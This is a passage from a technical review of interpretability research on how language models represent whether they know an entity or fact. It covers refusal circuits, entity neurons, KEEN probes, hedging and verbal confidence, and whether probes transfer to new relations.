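It is less clear that reduced attention causes the refusals. A model that extracts fewer facts about a player could just as well guess a birthplace as decline to give one. Ferrando and colleagues showed that the same latents affect both attention and refusals, but they did not test whether the refusals still occur when attention is held fixed. The unknown-entity latent could also promote refusal by a separate route, like the one described in work on another model.

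### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks with 30 million features. Like sparse autoencoder latents, only a few of these features are active at once. For each prompt, the researchers traced how the features influenced each other and the answer, then tested the resulting diagram by changing features in the original model.

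Lindsey and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the model continues a sentence about which sport he plays, it writes "Pickleball". When a user asks the same question in a chat, it apologizes and writes that it has no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drives this reply, and features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group. They infer that the model declines by default, and that something has to suppress this default before it can answer.

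Features specific to Michael Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Batkin's name does not activate these general features. When Lindsey and colleagues activated them artificially on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

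This circuit also accounts for one kind of made-up answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough eventually made the model decline. Apparently the model recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed its default refusal, but it then had no paper of his to give. An entity-level score would be of little help here, because a high score for Karpathy may well be correct.

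The evidence is a few selected examples from one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they had to make large changes compared with the features' normal activity. Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, whereas in Gemma 2 2B a single unknown-entity latent was enough to cause one. The features for Jordan may have kept the default refusal suppressed, or the circuit may be incomplete.

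The two studies are good evidence that chat models use a recognition signal when they decline to answer. Their results are less consistent on whether features for known or unknown entities matter more. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the unknown-entity latent affected refusals, while in Claude 3.5 Haiku the clearest effects came from features for known entities.

### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of entity recognition in single neurons. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network. It adds a fixed vector to the hidden state when it detects a certain pattern there. An entity cell is a neuron that does this for one particular entity. The name alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

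Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities from PopQA and placed each name in short phrases, such as "The origin of Donald Trump". They measured every neuron at the last entity token and expressed its activation as z, the number of standard deviations above or below its average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

and took the top one as the candidate cell. The score favors neurons that respond to the name strongly and about equally in every phrase. A neuron with z-values of 8 and 10 has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81.

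Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which weakens this score. A neuron with z-values of 2.000 and 2.001 would score about 8,000, and with more than 500,000 neurons in the model, a few such coincidences are likely. But they can't explain most of the results. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest findings, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. In the version further trained to follow instructions, the same neuron ranked first for 190 of the 200 entities.

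To test whether a cell matters, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a negative number. They measured the effect on a scale where 1 is the intact model's recall and the low end is its recall when unfamiliar names replace the entity's. Multiplying Barack Obama's cell by −3 lowered recall about him from 1 to 0.123 and left recall about Donald Trump at 0.996. The model wrote as fluently as before but recalled little more about Obama than it would with an unfamiliar name in his place. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss.

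Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse: they replaced the name in a question with the letter X, set the hidden state there to an average over entities, and activated a single cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, activating the right cell put the first token of a correct answer among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's cell did so 1.8% of the time, as did the average state alone. The 63.3% figure may be too high, because they tried nine activation strengths for each entity and kept the best.

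An entity's neuron usually responds to different forms of the entity's name, such as misspellings of Obama's name, "FBI" and its full form, or "Paris" in several scripts, so it does not depend on one exact string. But the published list of neurons suggests that some respond to the last word of a name rather than to the entity. Atlético de Madrid has the same neuron as Madrid, the Empire of Japan the same as Japan, and Helen of Troy the same as Troy. This may be because Yona and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the name.

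Results varied widely among the seven models. The table gives those for which the two tests are most comparable.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, entities recalled after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The activation test here uses up to five neurons per entity. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 still had 123 cells that passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, only 42 entities passed both this test and a check that the model could answer questions about them. In OLMo, suppressing a cell also harmed recall about the comparison entity, so the loss was not selective. Outside the Qwen family, the candidate cells were also spread over more layers and lay deeper in the model. A single neuron can therefore give access to an entity in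 Qwen2.5-7B for many famous names, but this can't be assumed elsewhere. Estimating a model's knowledge is also least useful for famous names, because its accuracy on them is rarely in doubt.

### Recognizing a name and storing its facts

Recognizing a name is different from having stored facts about it. The Karpathy example shows that a model can recognize a name without being able to answer questions about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how often this happens in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study compared famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group.

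A linear probe on the hidden states separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. A simpler measure of how concentrated the activations are separated famous from obscure but real names at 0.96 to 1.00, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking odd. Factual accuracy did not follow the same pattern. The table shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five sampled answers.

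| Model | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

Small models often identified the person correctly but then added invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict grades are somewhat too low because they also mark down answers cut off by a length limit. But even on the lenient grades, the smallest model failed on 36 of 42 athletes, though it could distinguish their names from invented ones almost perfectly. Distinguishing famous names from invented ones is too easy a test to show whether recognition improves with model size.

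Predicting which of the famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but results were inconsistent across models and grading thresholds, and Brzezinka calls the 0.93 result suggestive.

Signals for individual facts also seem to exist. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent at the end of the question that separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it is active in passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Tamoyan and colleagues trained linear probes, also at the end of the prompt, to predict whether Gemma 2 2B could recall a specific fact, and reached 0.90. But their labels leave out the hard cases, because a fact counts as known only if most of the correct tokens rank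 among the model's top 500 choices, and as forgotten only if most fall in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary.

Recognizing a name and recalling facts about it appear to be separate but connected. In Qwen2.5-7B, a cell in the early layers identifies the entity and gives access to many facts at once. In Gemma 2, a recognition signal in the middle layers influences how much information attention heads in later layers extract. A model can also recognize a name without recalling facts about it, as the small Polish models mostly did.

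A high KEEN score could therefore come from recognition, stored facts, or both. The score's correlation with accuracy among real entities suggests that it reflects more than a yes-or-no judgment of familiarity. However, the interventions described here all acted on latents, features or neurons found by other means, and none changed the hidden state along KEEN's own weights. There is good evidence that models use a recognition signal, but no evidence yet that they use KEEN's graded estimate.

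## Does the estimate agree with the model's own hedging?

The experiments on refusals changed a model's internal signals and recorded how its answers changed. A simpler check is to see whether an unmodified model hedges on the entities that a probe scores low. A model hedges when it expresses ignorance or doubt, such as "I don't know", instead of giving a plain answer. If KEEN's score and the model's hedging both depend on how much the model knows about an entity, the model should hedge more when the score is lower.

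### KEEN scores and hedged questions

Gottesman and Geva tested this on Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B. They asked each model a set of common questions about each entity, calculated the share of replies that contained a hedging phrase, and compared it with the score from KEEN's vocabulary variant. In both models, the score falls as the share of hedged replies rises. They show this only in a plot and report no correlation or slope, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

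To find hedges, the researchers read through the models' replies and collected twelve phrases. They counted a reply as hedged if it contained any of these phrases word for word. Five express doubt or ignorance: "I don't know", "I'm not sure", "I'm not entirely sure", "nobody knows" and "I'm sorry". Four ask for more detail: "clarify your question", "provide more context", "could you provide more information" and "could you please provide more". The other three, "can anyone help me", "could you help me" and "I can't seem to find the answer", sound like the person asking the question.

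Those last three probably come from Pythia, which only continues text. Its training corpus, the Pile, includes posts from question-and-answer websites, so Pythia may continue a question as if it were part of a forum post. People are more likely to post questions about obscure things, so the phrases could still track how obscure an entity is, but they would not show that Pythia is reporting its own ignorance.

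Requests for detail pose a different problem because they may reflect an ambiguous name. KEEN's data include an entity called "Recovery", a title that several albums and films share. Asking which one the user means could be reasonable even if the model has information about all of them. The ambiguity could also lower the model's accuracy and KEEN's score, since the name alone does not identify the work. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a model's answer is correct and whether the question can be answered, but the list of phrases mixes the two.

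### How much of the agreement is automatic?

A plain "I don't know" contains no accepted answer, so it counts as wrong in the accuracy that KEEN learns to predict. If h is the share of questions on which the model gives such a reply, and c is its accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = (1 − h) × c

Suppose c is 0.6 for every entity, so the model is equally reliable about all of them when it gives an answer. Its accuracy on an entity is then 0.6 if it never hedges, 0.3 if it hedges half the time, and 0 if it always hedges. All differences in accuracy would come from hedging, so a probe trained on accuracy would be a hedging detector, and its scores would fall as the hedged share rose.

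A hedged reply can still be graded correct if it contains the right answer, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it was Paris." Gottesman and Geva also count a question as correct if the model answers any version of it correctly, so a hedge on one version doesn't necessarily make the question count as wrong. But most hedges probably lower accuracy, and some agreement between hedging and KEEN's score follows from the grading alone.

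Suppose a model is asked ten questions about a composer and ten about a footballer, and answers four correctly for each. It replies "I don't know" to the other six questions about the composer, but gives confident wrong answers to the other six about the footballer. A probe that predicts accuracy perfectly would score both entities 0.4, even though the model hedged on six of the composer questions and none of the footballer questions. If KEEN gave the composer 0.35 and the footballer 0.45, and the same happened across many such pairs, its scores would be related to hedging in a way that accuracy does not explain.

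The useful comparison is therefore between entities with equal accuracy. The simplest group is the entities for which the model answers no questions correctly, so every response is either a hedge or a wrong answer. Each entity would need more than five or six questions, though. With so few, the model can have the same measured accuracy on two entities while knowing one better, and hedging might reflect that difference.

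Another option is to leave hedged questions out of the accuracy. The composer's accuracy then rises to 1, because the model was right on every question it tried to answer, and the footballer's stays at 0.4. If a probe trained on this target still gave lower scores to entities with more hedging, the way hedges are graded could not be the reason.

Even a single correlation would help. If KEEN's score is related to hedging only through accuracy, and the relationships are roughly linear, the expected correlation is

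r(score, hedging) = r(score, accuracy) × r(accuracy, hedging)

For Pythia 12B, the first number on the right, the score's correlation with accuracy, is 0.64. If accuracy and hedging correlate at −0.5, the score should correlate with hedging at −0.32 even if the two have no other connection. A correlation of −0.5 between the score and hedging would be more interesting, because it would leave a partial correlation of −0.27 after controlling for accuracy. Gottesman and Geva suggest that a model's hedging may depend on features of the entity's hidden state, much as KEEN's score does. Their plot is compatible with this, but hedging would also fall as the score rises if the score only predicted accuracy.

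### "I don't know" compared with a wrong answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared hedges with wrong answers on individual questions. They told their models to answer in a fixed format, but some models replied "I don't know" to some questions anyway. The researchers labeled these replies as failures, like wrong answers. Their probe scores each question by how far its hidden state lies along the line from the average state for failed questions to the average state for those answered correctly.

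Questions that the model answered with "I don't know" consistently scored further toward the failure end than questions it attempted and got wrong. This is better evidence of a link with hedging than KEEN's plot, because both kinds of reply have the same label. However, it is also only a plot, and it covers only a selection of models and datasets. The paper describes the correlation as strong but does not report a coefficient or the number of "I don't know" replies.

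In one example from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct was asked for people's years of birth. One of the lowest-scoring failures is an "I don't know" for "Victoria (Royal Family from Germany)", born in 1840, a description that could fit several people. The highest-scoring correct answers are for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The researchers add that wrong answers with high scores are often off by only a few years, but their two examples don't support this well. The model was ten years off for A. A. Milne, and the entry for the painter Kazimir Malevich lists 1962 as his correct year of birth, although he was born in 1879.

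Part of the separation may be built into the probe. If a share q of the failures are "I don't know" replies, the probe's direction is

w = (1 − q)(μ_right − μ_wrong) + q(μ_right − μ_IDK)

Here each μ is the average hidden state for one kind of reply. The second term points away from "I don't know" questions by construction. Suppose these make up 10% of failures but lie five times as far from the correct answers as the wrong answers do. The first term then has a relative size of 0.9 and the second 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so 10% of the failures would strongly influence the direction. Training the probe without "I don't know" replies and then using it to score those replies would remove this problem.

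It also matters where in the text the hidden state is read. Near the end of the prompt, it may already reflect whether the model is about to write a year or "I don't know". KEEN uses the hidden state at the name, in a neutral sentence that does not ask for an answer, so this information is missing and the result may not hold for KEEN.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes predicting an abstention from measuring uncertainty, and compares a hidden-state probe with first-token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer. When the comparison included abstentions, the probe's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.37 higher than entropy's in LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models, and entropy was near or below chance in LLaMA and Gemma. A likely reason is that refusals tend to start with the same few words, so a model about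 to write "I don't know" can put nearly all its probability on one first token even when it can't answer the question.

Entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did, scoring 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71. The probe had learned to predict whether any of six answers would be correct, not how sure the model is of a wrong answer. KEEN's training also treats all failures alike, so we should not expect its score to separate confident errors from uncertain ones.

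### Confidence stated in words

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked each model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer a question correctly, without showing it an answer. The table compares the AUROCs of these percentages with those of the probe, which they trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

| Model | Trivia, stated | Trivia, probe | Birth years, stated | Birth years, probe |
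|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.804 | 0.499 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.580 | 0.826 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.643 | 0.758 | 0.637 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.619 | 0.735 | 0.605 | 0.825 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.570 | 0.796 | 0.625 | 0.760 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.515 | 0.734 | 0.500 | 0.680 |

The probe also did better for all six models on questions about which country a city is in and which country won an Olympic event. It sometimes did worse outside factual recall. On simple arithmetic with Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.835 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.913.

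An AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 often means that a model gives nearly the same percentage every time, because ties count as half. This may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B, apparently a base model with no training to follow instructions. Coarse answers also limit the other models' scores. A model that replies "100%" to 60% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, and "90%" to the rest, scores only (1 + 0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.55. The probe also had the advantage of training on thousands of graded questions, while the model stated its confidence without any such training.

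Ferrando and colleagues asked about entities instead of questions, using prompts such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "Yes" on unknown entities, which they interpret as a sign that the model struggles to express its uncertainty.

The reply can still contain information despite the lean toward "Yes". Ferrando and colleagues measured the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No", the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. A difference of 2 makes "Yes" about seven times as likely as "No". If the difference were always near 4 for known entities and near 2 for unknown ones, the model would claim to know all of them, but a threshold at 3 would separate the two groups perfectly. The paper reports only average differences, so the overlap between the groups is unknown.

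Models also hedge too rarely for hedging to be a good guide to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Unprompted hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. When the models attempted questions that were ambiguous because context was missing, they stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing in only 27 of 471 answers.

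If Vicuna's hedging is similarly unreliable, even a perfect knowledge probe would correlate only weakly with it, so a weak correlation would not be evidence against KEEN. A very strong correlation would be suspicious, because it would suggest that the probe had learned how the model answers instead of what it knows.

Some evidence suggests that models represent what they know separately from how much they hedge. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction in the hidden states governs how uncertain a model's wording is. This direction correlates only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which is high when a model gives answers with different meanings to the same question. The mismatch between the two predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. A model may therefore have a usable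 internal sign that it doesn't know something and still write a confident sentence.

### Specific answers about invented names

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* tests whether the Pythia models use a milder kind of hedging, retreating to vaguer statements when they don't recognize a name. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the situation requires but assert only what they know. For example, someone who knows little about the cyclist Allan Peiper can say that he was born in "a region in his country", which is less informative than "Victoria" but still true.

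The researchers collected 4,492 facts covering eight relations, including where a person was born, where a company is headquartered and what position an athlete plays. They then had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, replace the real names with invented names that suggest a similar background, such as Australian-sounding names for Peiper.

Pythia's training text, the Pile, is public, so they could check whether the invented names were new to the model. For each relation, they searched the Pile for 1,000 names, half real and half invented. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. This is a more direct test of familiarity than page views or a quiz. They did not search for every name, so some invented ones may belong to real people or companies in the corpus.

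The study's linear probe, which tells real names from invented ones, reached an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It found some signal even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. The probe worked best on layers just before the middle of each model. Names in questions about where people were born and died were the hardest to classify, perhaps because more of the invented names in that group appear in the Pile.

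A second probe, applied just before the completion, predicted whether the model would write something specific or generic. It performed at chance in the early layers but became accurate in the later ones, where it was more accurate for the 12-billion-parameter model than for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek-R1 32B labeled the completions. It agreed with human annotators on 87.4% of specificity labels and 94.1% of labels for whether a completion followed from the correct answer.

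The models' hidden states distinguish real from invented names and predict how specific the completion will be, but the models still wrote specific completions for the overwhelming majority of both kinds of name. A specific place is often right for a real person, but an invented person has no birthplace, so a named city is almost certain to be a fabrication.

A model might name a specific city only because its first word happened to lead there. To check this, the researchers compared the surprisal of ready-made completions, some specific but wrong and others generic but correct. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, so more probable text has lower surprisal. The generic completions had lower surprisal in smaller models, while the specific ones had lower surprisal in larger models. More context about the entity in the prompt also shifted the balance toward the specific completions.

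Averaging over tokens may exaggerate the preference for specific answers. Suppose a city's name has four tokens. The first has a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits, and the other three are nearly certain given the first, so the average is 2.5 bits per token. If "his hometown" has two tokens with a probability of 1/16 each, its average is 4 bits, although the whole phrase is four times as likely as the city. If the researchers averaged this way, long names would have an advantage. However, this can't explain the specific completions that the models wrote on their own.

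### Could the spelling give the invented names away?

Gemma was told to invent names that resemble the real ones, but it may still have favored certain patterns, such as common first names with common surnames. A probe could use these patterns to tell real names from invented ones without detecting whether Pythia has seen a name before. The study reports no baseline that uses only the letters of the names, so we can't tell how much these patterns contributed to the probe's accuracy.

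One obvious pattern in the names would not be enough to explain an AUROC of 0.9. If 40% of invented names and 5% of real ones shared a certain style, that style alone would give an AUROC of (1 + 0.40 − 0.05)/2 ≈ 0.68. A single yes-or-no clue would reach 0.9 only if it occurred 80 percentage points more often in one group than in the other. But a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a probe could combine many weak clues. The better results in larger models don't rule this out, since those models may also represent spelling and style in more detail.

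In another model, Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent responds to "Michael Joordan", which could be because the spelling is odd or because the model never learned the name. The latent also responds to "Wilson Brown", so an odd spelling isn't needed to activate it.

A good control would be to invent names by swapping the surnames of real people. Each first name and surname would then occur equally often among real and invented names, and only the combination would be new. A second check would be to train a simple classifier on letter sequences. If it also reached 0.9 on Gemma's names, the probe's result would be weak evidence that the model recognizes real names.

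### Models that never learned to hedge

Even if the probe does detect recognition, the specific completions are not surprising. Pythia learned to continue the texts in the Pile, and nobody trained it further to admit ignorance. After "was born in", those texts usually give a place or a date, and almost never a vague phrase like "his hometown". A city is a plausible continuation whether or not the model knows the person, and a larger model that imitates its training text more closely should give it a higher probability.

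*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found the same separation in a model of Classical Chinese, trained from scratch with no later stage to shape its answers. The model's internal signal grew stronger during training, but it did not express uncertainty in words at any checkpoint. Both results suggest that training a model to predict text can produce an internal signal of what it knows without training it to use that signal. Gemma's chat version, by contrast, does use such a signal when it refuses to answer.

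This also means that KEEN's two hedging results aren't equally strong evidence that models hedge based on what they know. Vicuna was trained on conversations that showed how an assistant responds when it can't answer, so its hedges could plausibly depend on what it knows. Pythia had no such training, and its hedges may agree with KEEN's estimates because of the kinds of text in which people ask about obscure things.

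## Does a probe work for relations and kinds of entity it was not trained on?

Gottesman and Geva tested KEEN on entities that were not in its training data, with questions drawn from the same 42 relations as the training questions. The results therefore show that KEEN works for new entities with familiar relations, but not whether it works for a new relation, such as the year a company was founded, or a new kind of entity, such as a disease.

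KEEN's target is average accuracy over these relations, and the paper reports no test with some of them held out. It would be easy to leave questions about parents, spouses, siblings and children out of the training accuracies, then correlate the probe's scores for the test entities with accuracy on those questions alone. The closest result in the paper is the transfer to biographies, which contain many claims outside the 42 relations. But biographies also mention birthplaces and occupations, so that test mixes new relations with familiar ones.

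The average also covers different facts for different kinds of entity. A film's score estimates how well the model knows the film's credits, while a politician's score estimates how well it knows their birthplace, citizenship and perhaps party.

KEEN's rescaling of the hidden states is a further problem for a new kind of entity. If a number in the hidden state ranges from −2 to 3 across films and people but is 5 for a disease, its scaled value is 1.4, outside the 0 to 1 range on which the probe learned its weights. Even companies are close to being a new kind, because only 80 entities in the data have a question about their headquarters.

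Like KEEN, most other probes of entity states have been shown to work only on entities left out of training. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* and *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) both train a separate probe for each relation and test it this way. *Inside-Out* (2025), which trains a probe to check proposed answers, tried both one probe per relation and a single probe for four relations, and kept the single probe because the conclusions were similar. This is mild evidence that relations can share a probe, though all four were in its training data.

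### What one score for Napoleon leaves out

Suppose a model answers six of ten questions about Napoleon correctly, and a perfect probe gives him a score of 0.6. The score would be the same whichever six the model answered correctly. If we use that score to predict whether each answer is correct, every question gets 0.6, so the AUROC among the questions about Napoleon is 0.5, the same as guessing.

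The score can still help when the questions concern many entities. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly for half of the entities and 20% for the other half, an entity-level score that perfectly separates the two halves has an AUROC of 0.80 over all the questions, without distinguishing between questions about the same entity.

One can divide the accuracy on a question into parts:

accuracy = overall average + entity part + relation part + combination part

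The table gives invented accuracies for two people and three relations, each averaged over many wordings of the question.

| | Citizenship | Birthplace | School attended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous general | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Minor composer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The general's entity part is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the relation part for birthplace is 0. Adding both to the overall average of 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.7 for the general's birthplace. The model reaches 0.9, so the combination part is 0.2. Over all six cells, the mean squares of the three parts are 0.04 for entities, 0.06 for relations and 0.02 for combinations, which add up to the total variance of 0.12.

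An entity-level probe can explain only the variance due to the entity, here a third of the total. A classifier that uses the relation and ignores the name can explain only the variance due to the relation, which is half. A question-level probe can explain both, plus the variance due to the specific combination of entity and relation. But it can also do well without capturing the combination, by detecting that a person is famous and that questions about citizenship are easy.

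In the earlier estimates for Pythia 12B, a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.2275, of which 0.059 comes from differences between entities. The rest was treated as luck when measuring an entity's accuracy, but for a particular question, most of it comes from the relation and from the specific combination of entity and relation. Even a perfect entity-level score would therefore explain only about 26% of the variance in single answers, and KEEN's score explains about 16%.

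### A direction trained on trivia

The most thorough test on new relations and new kinds of entity uses question-level probes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA, whose questions range over many topics, and tested it, without retraining, on four datasets that each ask for one thing: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, the country that won an Olympic event, or the result of a simple sum. They also tested it on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

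Their probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question. It has no weights to fit, only the average states for right and wrong answers:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands, with μ_right = (3, 1) and μ_wrong = (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. Its second number doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second number.

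Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose which layer to probe in each of six models. Scores were poor in the early layers and leveled off near the middle. For example, the best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The baseline classifiers were trained on question embeddings from an OpenAI model, which contain nothing specific to the model under test. The table shows the direction's AUROC minus that of the classifier that transferred better, a logistic regression.

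| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.048 | +0.092 | +0.069 | +0.057 | +0.330 | −0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.067 | +0.125 | +0.208 | +0.202 | +0.386 | −0.074 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.049 | +0.077 | +0.134 | −0.036 | +0.437 | +0.017 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | −0.055 | +0.116 | +0.216 | +0.037 | +0.510 | −0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.050 | +0.087 | +0.170 | +0.007 | +0.289 | +0.020 |
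| Ministral 8B | −0.055 | +0.057 | +0.158 | +0.044 | +0.390 | −0.020 |

On trivia, the embedding classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, and a decision-tree classifier beat it for all six. On cities and birth years, the direction did better than both every time. The classifiers may have learned which topics a model is weak on, which would explain this pattern. Every question in the Cities set has the same topic and relation, so knowing a model's weak topics doesn't help there, and only differences between cities can raise the AUROC. The direction reached 0.73 to 0.88 on that set, so it must detect something about how well the model knows each city.

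These gains come from the paper's table of scores, which does not match the ranges in its text, such as 10 to 22 points for birth years. The text also describes the direction as the strongest method on medals, although the embeddings scored higher for Qwen. The gains on sums are inflated because the embedding classifier scored as low as 0.337, well below guessing. The direction scored 0.28 to 0.36 above guessing.

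Embeddings are also a limited control, because another model's hidden states might have predicted success nearly as well as the model's own, as Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses even simpler baselines, the prompt's word frequencies and length.

The relations may not have been entirely new, because TriviaQA is so broad that some of its questions very likely concern countries, dates of birth or the Olympics. Training on one narrow dataset and testing on another is a stricter test. In those tests, directions trained on cities or birth years transferred well only sometimes, and most directions from different narrow datasets were nearly at right angles. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that some of the directions pick up cues specific to one dataset. Transfer was most consistent in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

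Variety in the training questions therefore matters more than their number. As few as 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. This supports a linear representation of correctness less strongly than the paper claims, because the direction is a difference between two averages, which takes few examples to stabilize whatever the shape of the data.

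### Why word problems are different

On GSM8K, the direction scored between 0.499 and 0.601, and training on more trivia questions did not help. The choice of layer may explain part of this failure. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the best layer for each test set, the score for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.499 at layer 76 to 0.625 at layer 32, and its score on simple sums rose from 0.835 to 0.979 at the same layer. But choosing the layer this way requires graded examples from the new task, and 0.625 is still a weak result.

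Directions trained on GSM8K classified about two thirds of its problems correctly, compared with half for guessing. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the model will solve a word problem, but the trivia direction misses most of it. This is plausibly because a fact is either available or not by the end of the question, while a word problem takes several steps and the model can make a mistake in any of them.

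The failure matters little for questions about entities, but it shows that the trivia direction is not a general predictor of whether the model will succeed.

### The ranking transfers better than the cutoff

Acting on a score requires a cutoff as well as a good ranking, and the cutoffs transferred much less well than the rankings. The table gives results for the Cities set. The third column uses the direction and cutoff from trivia, and the last column uses a direction and cutoff from other city questions.

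| Model | AUROC, trained on trivia | Share classified correctly, trained on trivia | Share classified correctly, trained on cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.714 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.880 | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.842 | 0.515 | 0.762 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.879 | 0.612 | 0.802 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.880 | 0.771 | 0.811 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.840 | 0.500 | 0.774 |

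Guessing appears to score 0.5 here. The trivia cutoff scores between 0.500 and 0.503 on GSM8K for every model, although each solves fewer than half of the problems.

Ministral's trivia direction ranks cities well but classifies them no better than guessing, probably because nearly all city questions fall on the same side of the cutoff. These questions share their wording and topic, which can shift all their hidden states along the direction by the same amount. For example, if known cities score around 5 and unknown ones around 3, a cutoff at 4 would separate them, but a cutoff at 0 labels them all as known.

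Moving the cutoff alone would recover most of the lost accuracy. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 allows a classifier with the best cutoff to get about 76% right, close to the 77.4% that Ministral reaches after training on cities. A question-level probe's estimate of how well the model knows an entity can therefore transfer to a new relation even when its estimate of the relation's difficulty is wrong.

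### Do sparse autoencoder latents transfer better?

A single latent might transfer better than a probe with thousands of weights, because it has less room to overfit to one dataset. The latents of Ferrando and colleagues work for players, films, cities and songs, but this does not show whether they transfer to new kinds of entity, because all four kinds were used to select them.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using the chat version of Gemma 2. They studied answerability, mostly with questions that come with a text. In SQuAD, their main training set, the model reads a passage and a question, and the question is answerable only if the passage contains the answer. This largely tests reading comprehension, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a model has memorized.

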